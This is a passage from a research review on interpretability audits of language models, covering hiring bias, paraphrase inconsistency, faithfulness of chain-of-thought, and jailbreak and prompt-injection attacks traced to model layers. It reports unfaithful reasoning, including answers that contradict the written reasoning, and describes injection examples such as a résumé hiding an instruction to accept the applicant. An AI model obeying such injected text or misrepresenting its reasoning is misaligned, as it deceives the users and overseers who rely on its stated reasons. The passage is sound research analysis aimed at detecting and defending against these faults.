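|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 2B, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | −12.5 |

The edit reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In Llama's hiring decisions, the edit reversed the bias and made it larger. The hiring rate for white names rose from 50% to 85%, while the rate for Asian names fell from 83% to 20%.

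The size of the subspace may partly explain the mixed results. In Gemma it had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, which is a lot for race alone, so it probably contained other information too. Removing the subspace entirely, instead of averaging it, made Gemma reject every job applicant. Removing 500 random dimensions did the same, so the rejections were probably caused by general damage to the model.

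The edit also transferred poorly. A subspace that the researchers found on Gemma's admissions prompts did cut the bias score for hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit reduced acceptance rates from around 40% to 5% or less. When the prompt stated the applicant's race directly, the edit reduced bias sharply, but averaging the whole activation reduced it almost as much, so the result isn't evidence that the subspace captured race in particular.

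Karvonen and Marks's method transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's, and several differences between the studies could explain this. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, rather than 2 or 3 billion. They changed one direction per attribute instead of hundreds of dimensions, and computed each direction from simple averages. Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce decisions on one kind of prompt, at one layer and one position, which makes it easier to fit features of that prompt by accident. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same models and résumés, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

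### Steering a model's estimate of competence

An applicant's group might also change a model's estimate of how competent the person is. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an estimate in three small models. They derived an expertise direction from the average difference in activations between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". A person's expertise score is the projection of the model's activation onto this direction.

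To check that the direction affects decisions, they steered the models along it in a hiring task with the same 111 IT résumés. They also tried a second direction, which they derived by comparing résumés that suited a job with résumés that didn't. The table gives the percentage of candidates each model hired:

| Direction | Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Gemma 2 2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
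| Expertise | Gemma 2 9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Expertise | Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |
| Suitability for the job | Gemma 2 2B | 39.4 | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Suitability for the job | Gemma 2 9B | 71.4 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Suitability for the job | Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 95.3 | 100.0 |

The expertise and suitability directions can both clearly change hiring decisions, but that doesn't mean the models normally use them to decide. Llama often gave higher expertise scores to the candidates it rejected than to those it hired. Steering it along directions for collaboration and adaptability also changed its hiring rate, and most of these directions are similar to each other, so the effect may not be specific to expertise. Another problem is that the researchers chose the suitability direction's layer and position by finding where it most increased the "yes" score on 20 prompts from the same set of IT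 résumés.

The paper's main claim is that race, gender and income shift the expertise score even when the model's behaviour looks the same for every group. The researchers asked the models 2,000 work-related questions, added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and recorded the expertise score and the reading level of the answer. The text reports racial differences in the score, for example that Gemma 2 2B scored white and black users above Hispanic and Asian ones. But the chart caption for these results reports no significant differences by gender or race. The hiring results have the same contradiction. The text describes internal signals that differ between groups, while the appendix reports no significant differences in hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma 2 2B, average expertise scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 34.9 to 35.1.

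The evidence is better for income. All three models gave simpler answers to users who described themselves as "low income" than to "high income" users. But this difference appears in the output, so it isn't an example of hidden bias.

The hiring task also does not establish that the models treated the groups equally. Gemma 2 2B hired between 47% and 50% of each group, but the 95% intervals extend about 9 points either side, so a gap of several points could have gone unnoticed. The intervals were calculated as if the groups were separate samples, even though the résumés were identical. A paired analysis of the same answers would have been more sensitive.

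### Is a hidden difference a bias?

If better data did show that a woman's name lowers a model's expertise score but leaves its hiring rate unchanged, Fuentes and Mueller would call the model biased. They define bias as a mechanism by which irrelevant attributes inform a model's internal assessment of someone's abilities. This bias would be latent rather than expressed, because it would not change the model's output.

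The best argument for this definition is that no audit covers every prompt a model will receive. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested seemed fair until the prompt named a company, so whatever produces the gap was already present in them. In an exploratory analysis, they looked for warning signs of this by using attribution patching to rank sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the yes-or-no score. Models tended to show larger gaps with realistic prompts when more of their influential features related to race or gender. But the researchers studied only a few models, warned that their analysis left room for cherry-picking, and got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

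The opposing argument, often made against probes too, is that a model may contain information it doesn't use for a given decision. For instance, it needs to represent gender to use the right pronouns or translate into French. Almost any change to a prompt will shift almost any projection a little. If such a shift counted as bias, every model would be biased on every attribute, and an employer couldn't use the term to choose between models.

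Activation patching could settle many of these cases. In the run with a woman's name, a tester would set the expertise signal to its value under a man's name. If the decision score changes, the model is using the difference. The hiring rate may have stayed the same because another pathway offset the effect, or because few candidates were near the threshold. A different prompt or a closer decision could produce a gap in hiring rates, so "bias" is a reasonable name for it. If the score doesn't change on any realistic prompt, there is no evidence that the model uses the information it has, and "latent bias" is a misleading name. The steering experiments don't answer this question, because they moved the activations by at least five times the average difference between an expert and a novice, and the difference between two names would be far smaller.

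### Before and after alignment training

One possible source of the preference for black and female candidates is alignment training, in which developers train a model on selected examples to follow instructions and behave as people want. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after this training. The study tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, a model made 400 choices between two candidates who differed in their qualifications and often in their stated gender, race or disability status. The study then used a regression to separate the weight of each attribute from the weight of the qualifications.

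All 20 models with alignment training favoured women, and 18 favoured black candidates. On average, the models disadvantaged disabled candidates. The effects were modest. Between two otherwise equal candidates, the models would choose the woman over the man about 53% of the time, the black candidate over the white one 52% of the time, and the disabled candidate over the non-disabled one 48% of the time.

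Ten matched pairs, each consisting of a model before and after alignment, allow a causal comparison. Alignment training increased the advantages for women and black candidates by about 400% each and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are easy to misread, because the models chose almost at random before the training, and afterwards they gave far more weight to everything. The weight on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%. Dividing each group's effect by the effect of one more year of education gives a fairer picture:

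| Attribute | Effect before (log-odds) | Effect after (log-odds) | Worth in years of education, before | Worth in years of education, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

By this measure, alignment training barely changed the importance of gender and race relative to education, and it made disability less important. The larger absolute effects still matter to applicants, because a model's preferences mostly don't affect its decisions until it has been aligned. But the training seems to have strengthened existing preferences, along with the effects of other factors, more than it created new ones.

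Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models. They started with two candidates described as white, male and not disabled, and changed one label for the first candidate, for example to "disabled". At each layer, they measured how far the resulting change in the activation at the last position pointed towards choosing the first candidate. They changed only the input and read the activations without altering them. The measure is close to the label's actual effect on the decision at the last layer, but at earlier layers it resembles the logit lens and has the same limitation.

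In Olmo 3 32B, a model from the research institute Ai2, alignment training shifted the last-layer measure by +0.27 for women, +0.44 for black candidates and −0.08 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive but smaller than the other two. This pattern matches the hiring results but does not explain how they arise.

The researchers suggest that disability fares worst because of the training data. Olmo's data are public, and the safety portion mentions disability slightly less often than gender or race. Conversations arguing for equality are 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence so far is only a correlation in one family of models. A direct test would be to retrain the model with more such conversations about disability and see whether the penalty shrinks.

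### Why the direction differs

The studies agree that signals related to race, gender or competence inside these models can affect decisions, and that changing them can shrink a gap, at least in some models. They also agree that a model's bias depends heavily on the prompt. They seem to disagree about whom the models favour, but when it comes to black and white applicants the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Karvonen and Marks and Wang and colleagues both found an advantage for black candidates in nearly all the aligned models they tested. Even the Llama model that Nguyen and Tan tested hired more applicants with black names than with white ones. The exception is Gemma 2B, and its preference reversed when the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name:

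| Gemma 2B's admission rate | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race suggested by a name | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| Race stated in the prompt | 68% | 57% | 71% | 19% |

The qualifications came from the same ranges in both cases, so changing the cue alone seems to have turned a 12-point advantage for white applicants over black ones into a 38-point disadvantage. Unlike a name, a stated race is unambiguous, and it may resemble the discussions of discrimination in a model's alignment data. If so, training against discrimination could have overcorrected where race is obvious and left older associations with names in place. None of the studies tests this explanation.

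It can't be the full explanation, because the larger models favoured black candidates when they saw only names. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain that preference either. Meta's description of its culture praises diversity, but when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, the gaps stayed about the same size. Gaps in the same direction appeared when the prompt described the data-analysis company Palantir and a job in Texas. Newer or larger models may have had more training against discrimination, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names while most later models favoured black ones.

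The results for GPT-2 don't contradict any of this, because Vig and colleagues measured stereotypes about who does a job, such as linking nurses with "she". We can infer little from such a stereotype about whom a model would hire, since a model could have it and still prefer women for an engineering post.

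## Inconsistency: changed wordings and reasons that do not drive the decision

A test for inconsistent answers, unlike a test for bias, doesn't require anyone to judge which attributes should matter. If two wordings of a yes-or-no question mean the same thing and the model answers them differently, one of the answers is wrong. Medical images suit such tests well because a finding is either present or absent on the X-ray.

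### One X-ray, two answers

MedGemma 4B is a Google model that answers questions about medical images. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied how it responds when someone rephrases a question about a chest X-ray. For one image, the model answered "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung) with a confident yes, a decision score of 8.75, but answered "Is pleural fluid present?" with a narrow no, a score of −0.625.

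To see what differed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer 17 activation at the last prompt position into features. One feature, number 3818, had a strength of 0 for the first wording and 268 for the second. They removed this difference from the second run and then ran the later layers. The score rose to 2.0, so the answer became yes again.

Recovered share = (2.0 + 0.625) / (8.75 + 0.625) = 28%

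Doing the same with 10 other features recovered 8% on average. This control is weaker than it looks, because the researchers picked features that hardly differed between the two wordings. Removing a difference of almost zero should do almost nothing, whatever the feature represents, so the 8% is also hard to explain. A fairer control would move the activation just as far in random directions.

The 28% comes from a single pair of questions. A companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan's *PSF-Med* (2026), reports results for the same patch on 158 pairs that the model had answered inconsistently. The patch recovered an average of 45% of the gap (95% interval 40% to 50%). It restored the original answer in only 23 cases and recovered less than a quarter of the gap in 43. So the feature contributes to many of these inconsistencies but rarely explains one completely.

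It is less clear what the feature represents. The first paper describes it as active when a question asks whether a finding is present and silent when a question asks about ruling it out. But "Is there pleural effusion?" asks about presence, and the feature was silent. The authors suggest that the grammar of the question may explain this. The companion paper instead describes the feature as active for formal clinical wording and nearly silent for casual wording. Neither description fits the activations in the first paper:

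| Question | Expected if the feature tracks presence | Expected if it tracks formal wording | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this show pneumothorax?" | High | Low | 296 |
| "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" | Zero | High | 0 |
| "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" | High | High | 0 |
| "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?" | High | Low | 185 |

The patching results don't depend on the label, since a feature can affect a decision without anyone knowing what it stands for. But a hospital couldn't use either description to predict which questions are risky.

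The companion paper also set the feature to zero for every question. The share of questions with at least one contradictory answer fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. Zeroing another feature of similar average strength lowered the share only to 15.4%. This is better evidence than the single patch because the comparison feature was active and the test covered thousands of questions.

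### Repairing the model at a different place

Sadanandan and Behzadan then trained small add-on weights (LoRA) in layers 15 to 19, around the feature they had traced. The training rewarded the model for giving two wordings the same answer. This reward alone led the model to say yes to every question, which is consistent but useless, so they added a second reward for correct answers. On 158 test questions, separate from the 158 pairs used for tracing, flips fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change small enough to be chance. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

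Training the early layers reduced the inconsistency more than training the middle layers, which the tracing had suggested. On a validation set, the average difference in score between two wordings fell from 1.87 to 0.38 after training layers 15 to 19, and to 0.26 after training layers 0 to 10. This is probably because a change in the early layers can make the model represent the two wordings similarly before layer 17.

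A model can also have a low flip rate because it ignores the image, which is a worse fault. In the companion paper, MedGemma 27B gave contradictory answers to 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for the smaller 4B model. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model kept its answer 85% of the time, and the smaller one 66%. Some of the larger model's consistency therefore seems to come from ignoring the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend reporting both measures.

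### Political statements in different grammar

Paraphrases of a medical question can differ in several ways at once. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, changed the grammar in controlled ways instead. They rewrote 239 policy statements from websites that help voters compare parties, in up to six ways each. Four of the rewrites keep the meaning, for example by using the passive voice or replacing "request" with "make a request for". Two reverse it, by adding "not" or using an opposite such as "unable" for "able". Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters each rated every version 30 times on a seven-point agreement scale.

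The researchers counted a model as having a clear view only if the 95% interval for its average rating lay outside a narrow neutral band. A flip means that the model has clear but conflicting views on two versions of a statement. For example, it might agree with a statement but disagree with its passive version, or agree with both a statement and its negation. The highest flip rate for any rewrite was 27% in Gemma 3 4B and 23% in Qwen3 4B, compared with 19% in Gemma 3 12B and 14% in Qwen3 14B. Rewrites that reverse the meaning generally caused more flips than those that keep it.

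The larger models look more consistent, but they also gave clear views less often. Gemma 3 4B almost always gave one, while Gemma 3 12B did so only slightly more than half the time. The flip rate includes only pairs with two clear views, so a model can lower its rate by staying neutral. The ratings themselves are more informative than the flip rate. In Gemma 3 4B, rewrites that keep the meaning typically moved the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the rewrite, while random sampling moved it by 0.2 to 0.4.

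To trace these shifts, Huang and colleagues ran each model on the rewritten statement and copied in activations from the original statement, always at the last position of the prompt. They then measured how much of the gap between the two rating distributions this closed. Copying the whole output of a middle or late layer closed the most, and copying only the attention or MLP output closed much less.

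This result is weak evidence of where the inconsistency begins, because copying a late layer at the last position would restore the original rating wherever the difference arose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found where a patch is enough to restore the answer, not where the shift began. Finding the origin would require patching the earlier positions, where the wording differs.

The choice of pairs limits the result further. For rewrites that reverse the meaning, the researchers patched only pairs in which the model's answer correctly reversed, because a patch needs a difference to restore. These experiments therefore trace how a model handles "not" correctly and leave out cases where it agrees with both a statement and its negation. The two larger models rarely changed their answers on rewrites that keep the meaning, so the researchers traced true paraphrase errors only in the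 two 4B models.

### Instructions placed before the question

Developers usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied how 20 system prompts change the way 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, process 100 questions. At each layer, they calculated the similarity between the activations with and without the system prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted the layer as changed if the similarity was below 0.95.

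In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assign a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50% of layers on average, and prompts that set a format changed 45%. Safety prompts changed only 7%, about the same as neutral prompts like "You are a helpful assistant" (5%). Probes could still identify the type of prompt at every layer with at least 85% accuracy. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and they offer this to explain why users can so often get around them.

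Their causal test used 10 programming questions. For each model, they replaced the activations in the five layers that the prompts changed most with activations from a run without a system prompt, then did the same for the five layers that changed least. They measured the fraction of lines in the answer that looked like code. A model passed if replacing activations in the most-changed layers altered this fraction by at least one percentage point more than replacing them in the least-changed layers did.

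Sixteen of the 17 models passed. The test is easy to pass, but the three largest models passed by a wide margin, with changes of more than 42 points compared with less than 3. The comparison still favours the expected result, because replacing activations that a prompt barely altered changes very little. The control features in the MedGemma study have the same weakness.

The test also doesn't support the conclusion about safety. It measured the amount of code in an answer, and no experiment measured whether patching changes a refusal. The 100 questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and creative writing, so an instruction to refuse harmful requests would rarely have applied. A small internal change may also be enough to make a model refuse. Usama and Chang cite earlier work in which a single direction in the activations controlled whether a model refused. To test the claim, they would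 need harmful requests that a model refuses only because of its system prompt, and patches that remove the prompt's effect layer by layer.

### Testing whether written reasons matter

A model can also give reasons that do not drive its decision. Two 2023 papers introduced the main ways to test for this. Turpin and colleagues put biasing hints into prompts and found that models' explanations often didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed.

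These experiments detect two different faults. The explanation may omit a hint that influenced the answer, or the reasoning may have no effect on the answer. A model can have one fault without the other. When Claude rejected Todd Baker without mentioning race or gender, the name may have shaped its written reasons, and those reasons may then have fully determined the decision. Editing the reasons would show that they affected the decision, but not what had influenced them.

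The editing test has four steps:

1. Ask the model to reason through a problem, and save each step and the answer.
2. Change one step, for example by negating it, altering a number or deleting it.
3. Either keep the later steps as they were, or delete them and let the model write new ones.
4. Compare the new answer with the original.

The choice in the third step changes what the test measures. Suppose a model assessing a loan application writes that repayments would take 30% of the applicant's income, that this is below the limit of 35%, and that it should approve the loan. The tester changes 30% to 45%. If the tester keeps the later steps, the model may approve the loan only because the recommendation to approve is still in the text. The test then measures only the direct effect of the edited step. If the tester deletes the later steps, as in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay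 in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the model can use the new figure and reject the loan. It can also check the application, find that 45% is wrong and approve the loan.

The edit must also be narrow. Under the conditions in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), it may make the chosen claim false, but it must leave the problem and every other claim unchanged and must not reveal the answer the tester expects. Whoever or whatever writes the edit shouldn't see the original answer. Otherwise the model may copy a conclusion from the edited text and appear to have reasoned from it.

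Counting changed answers misses smaller effects, as it does in hiring tests. *LIFT* (2025) instead measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

Effect of step i = log p(answer | question, original reasoning) − log p(answer | question, reasoning with step i altered)

If changing a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 90% to 60%, the effect is log(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41, even though that answer is still the most likely.

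### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the editing test to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A program reversed the logic of the first reasoning step, and the agent wrote everything after it again. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity S of the old answer a and the new answer a* from 0 to 1. The sensitivity of the answer is then

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A trace counts as a violation if the answers are more similar than a set threshold and the edit was strong enough that the answer should have changed. The violation density is the fraction of traces that are violations.

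| Subject | Average sensitivity | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

The paper's best-known figure, a violation density of up to 0.77, is the overall rate for 30 traces, not the highest of these rates, although the paper describes a set of 500 questions. The rates by subject can't come from the same 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 traces and one that rounds to 96% needs at least 23, which makes 35 in total. Khanzadeh also doesn't state either threshold. The numbers are therefore too uncertain to use as estimates, but the contrast between facts and mathematics is large and has a plausible explanation. GPT-4o can recall a well-known fact without reasoning, but it often has to write out the steps of a calculation to get the answer.

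### Error correction or decoration?

In one of Khanzadeh's examples, the edited first step denied that humans are causing climate change. The agent still gave almost the same answer as before, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh considers this evidence that the reasoning was theatre. But a careful person who found a false sentence in their own notes would also disregard it and reach the right conclusion. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view, which he argues is good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. The claim about faithfulness doesn't follow if the agent used the later steps to find the error.

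Models trained to reason at length are very good at such recoveries. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning of nine such models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine had solved. They used seven kinds of disruption, including a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia, at five points in the reasoning. Each model then continued eight times from each disruption. In most conditions, the models reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem.

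These models would look highly unfaithful by Khanzadeh's measure, but other results suggest that they were using what they wrote. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning, which would be strange if the text had no function. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When another model paraphrased the reasoning, it kept the content but removed many of these expressions, and accuracy fell. So the written text did affect the answers, including through wording that carried no information about the problem. An unchanged answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect, unless the tester also reads what the model wrote between the edit and the answer.

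The largest of the recent studies takes this into account. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 7,186 problems, from mathematics and code to legal decisions. They began each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and let the model continue. They used only cases in which this argument opposed the model's usual conclusion. A model counted as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

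- Its ordinary reasoning and answer agreed with each other.
- After the flawed argument, its reasoning and answer still formed a coherent whole. It could change its mind, but only if it identified what was wrong.
- The flawed argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly on the second condition. Typically a model abandoned a line of argument without explanation, or reasoned to one answer and gave another. Han and colleagues call some of these cases silent corrections. The final answer may be right, but the written reasoning supports a different one. This is a fault in the record even if the model had a good reason for the change.

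The third condition brings back part of the original problem. A model that spots the flaw at once, explains it and reaches its usual conclusion passes the second condition, but the formula still counts it as unfaithful because neither the conclusion of its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Such cases can't account for most of the failures, because the third condition was a less common cause than the second. But they probably make 49.7% an overestimate of how often reasoning misrepresents the decision.

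Faithfulness ranged from 73% for Qwen3-32B to 26% for Magistral Small, and model size didn't predict it reliably. The training method seems to matter more. In two model families, Han and colleagues compared versions that differed only in their later training. Adding reinforcement learning to training on worked examples lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct final answers, so it did little to encourage explanations that matched them.

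### Problems with no answer to remember

Another way to avoid the objection is to use problems whose answers a model can't already know. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about things with made-up names. To answer a question, a model had to follow two to six links from one name to the next, writing down each step. For each step, the researchers prepared a replacement name that would lead to a different, known final answer. An edit succeeds only if the model gives that particular answer, which makes the test stricter than one that counts any disruption.

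When the researchers edited a name in the 4B model's written reasoning, the model gave the answer expected from the edit 88.2% of the time. This is nearly the opposite of Khanzadeh's result for science questions. The correct facts were still in the prompt, so the model could have detected the error, but it usually followed the edited reasoning. The studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that the effect of written reasoning depends heavily on whether the model can reach the answer another way.

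Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tested the same steps by activation patching. They left the written name unchanged and, at layer 8 of 36, replaced the activations at its position with those for the other name. The model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. In matched cases, 111 edits worked only when made in the text and 14 only when made in the activations. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much a step matters.

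Patching may equally understate it. A patch at one layer leaves the original word in place in the layers below, where later positions can still use it. Even when the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which should have determined the whole chain, only 83% of answers changed as predicted. Text editing scored higher than this supposed ceiling, so at least some of the gap probably comes from the limits of patching.

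The 1.7B model relied on its steps less than the 4B model did. Patching gave the predicted answer in 68% of cases with two links but 30% with six, while the 4B model stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane describe the smaller model's reasoning on long problems as closer to narration. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend with size.

Hiring decisions differ from all these puzzles because they have no answer that a model could look up or calculate. In the study by Han and colleagues, models were faithful in 70% of legal decisions but only 28% of mathematics problems, perhaps because a legal argument can reasonably go more than one way. Hiring judgements can too, so a tester could avoid the problem of error correction by changing only the judgement and leaving the facts alone. In the reasoning Claude wrote for Todd Baker, the tester could call his government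 experience an asset instead of a drawback, which nothing in the résumé contradicts. If the model still rejected him, and did the same across many such résumés, error correction would be a poor explanation, and the stated reasons probably had little to do with the decision.

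## Vulnerabilities traced to components

In ordinary attack testing, testers imitate attackers by trying many inputs altered to cause a wrong decision, and they count how often the attacks work. This shows which inputs make the model fail, but not how it fails. Activation patching between a run in which the attack works and one in which it doesn't can show which component the failure passes through. Developers can then monitor that component, retrain it, or look for other inputs that exploit it.

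### A head that prefers Q

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) was the first paper to set out a method for tracing vulnerabilities to components. The tester finds the circuit for a task, generates inputs that make the model fail at it, and then locates the parts of the circuit that push the model towards the wrong answer on those inputs.

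Researchers tested GPT-2 Small on finishing acronyms, such as adding "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". To find the circuit responsible, they replaced each attention head's output with the output it gives when the third word is different. Three of the 144 heads mattered most: 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 (the first number is the layer). All three seem to attend to the third word and copy its first letter. An automated search then tried other third words until it had 1,000 acronyms that the model got wrong. Words beginning with A were about six times as common among these failures as in the original list, and words beginning with S about three times.

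Finally, the researchers calculated how much each head's output directly raises or lowers the score of each letter. When the right answer was A, all three heads favoured a wrong letter, and head 10.10 did so by far the most. It favoured Q, and the same happened when the right answer was S.

This last step is a calculation rather than an intervention, so it doesn't show that correcting head 10.10 would correct the acronym, because the final layer also reads the head's output and may respond to it. A tester could check by replacing the head's output on the failed acronyms with its average and seeing whether the A returns. The paper also doesn't explain why a word beginning with A leads to a Q.

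*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) uses activation patching to find the attention heads that attacks exploit in classifiers that flag toxic comments, then intervenes on them. Setting those heads to zero improved accuracy on attacked comments and preserved it on ordinary ones.

### Where larger models give in

By 2026, researchers had applied the approach to models more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 Small, though in these models they usually find a layer or a direction rather than an attention head with a known function. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of the work by comparing a model's attribution graphs on clean and attacked prompts.

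Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a strict role, such as customer service for a widget company, and sent it messages telling it to abandon the role. For each successful attack, they replaced the activation at the prompt's last position, one layer at a time, with the average activation from runs in which the model had resisted. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it restored refusal in 92% of cases. A probe could tell attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, so the activations contained this information many layers before replacing them had much effect.

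The best control used prompts that worked on some repeats and failed on others. Inserting the "resisted" average at layer 24 raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%. A random change of the same size lowered it to 15%, so general disruption alone doesn't explain the increase.

But the fault probably doesn't arise in layer 24. Replacing only that layer's attention output, or only its MLP output, restored refusals in 21% of cases. Most of the signal arrives from earlier layers, so Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a leverage point. It is a good place to read or change the outcome, but it doesn't explain the weakness the way a faulty head would.

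The peak came late in all five models, between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers. The size of the effect varied much more. On attacks from two public collections with more varied wording, the patch worked in only 12% of cases. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, the best rate was 21%. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each word, the rate was 6%, against 4% for a random change. In agents that act over several steps, the patch did no better than chance at any layer. Attacks can also do the most damage in agents, because agents can send messages and change files.

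### Instructions hidden in documents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into an email, web page or file that the model reads on someone else's behalf, and the model follows it. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a résumé for the screening model to accept the applicant.

Wen and colleagues tested their patch on 600 prompts with an instruction buried in retrieved text. It worked at most 43% of the time, and so did a random change of the same size. In a pilot with 44 successful attacks, they inserted the average from the direct attacks instead, and this flipped 95% of the decisions. Both kinds of attack may therefore pass through the same late layers, but the evidence is one small pilot.

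Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in which some of the material contains hostile instructions. They found a direction by comparing activations from runs in which the attack had succeeded with runs in which the agent had resisted. On new runs, they measured the activation's projection on this direction and pushed it down whenever it exceeded its usual value. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 20, on the same 96 runs each time, show how much the position of the edit matters:

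| Position of the edit | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No edit | 84% |
| Last position before the agent acts | 31% |
| The hostile instruction itself | 28% |
| A random position | 83% |

With the edit, the agent still completed 96% of its ordinary tasks.

The model's readable signal for distinguishing data from instructions is not enough to explain why these attacks work, although mistaking one for the other is a natural explanation. Yu and colleagues also found a direction for this distinction, and a probe could read it even when quotation marks and other formatting were misleading. But in a larger test on 240 Slack conversations, editing along this direction barely changed the attacks' success rate from its baseline of 35%. Editing along the direction derived from successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21%.

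That signal may not be specific to the difference between instructions and data. In another experiment, the researchers took two ordinary requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, and swapped only their values along this direction. When they did this in late layers, the model switched tools in 82% to 98% of cases. Both requests were instructions, so a direction that encoded only that difference should have had nearly the same value in both.

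### Detection and false alarms

Activations at a layer that carries the fault can also be used to detect attacks. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations at layer 24. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input (0.5 is guessing), was 0.993, compared with 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the layer 24 classifier caught every plain attack, while an ordinary text classifier caught 62.5%. The researchers see this as confirmation of their tracing, but a comparison of three layers is weak support. The test also used direct attacks, not documents.

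Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for a service that reads mostly harmless text. If one document in a thousand contains an attack, there will be about 50 false alarms for each attack.

A prompt-injection probe can also score highly by detecting something other than the injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that text length and position in the conversation gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, without any information from the model. Across six models, ordinary probes raised false alarms on 41% to 80% of conversations from which the researchers had removed the attack. Adding such harmless cases to the training data reduced the false-alarm rate to between 4% and 27%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against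 the agent.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods on 2,000 attacks per model and scored successful and failed attacks separately. One method, Attention Tracker, relies on the observation, as *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, that an attack draws the model's attention away from the user's task and towards the injected text. The table gives the AUROC for each method:

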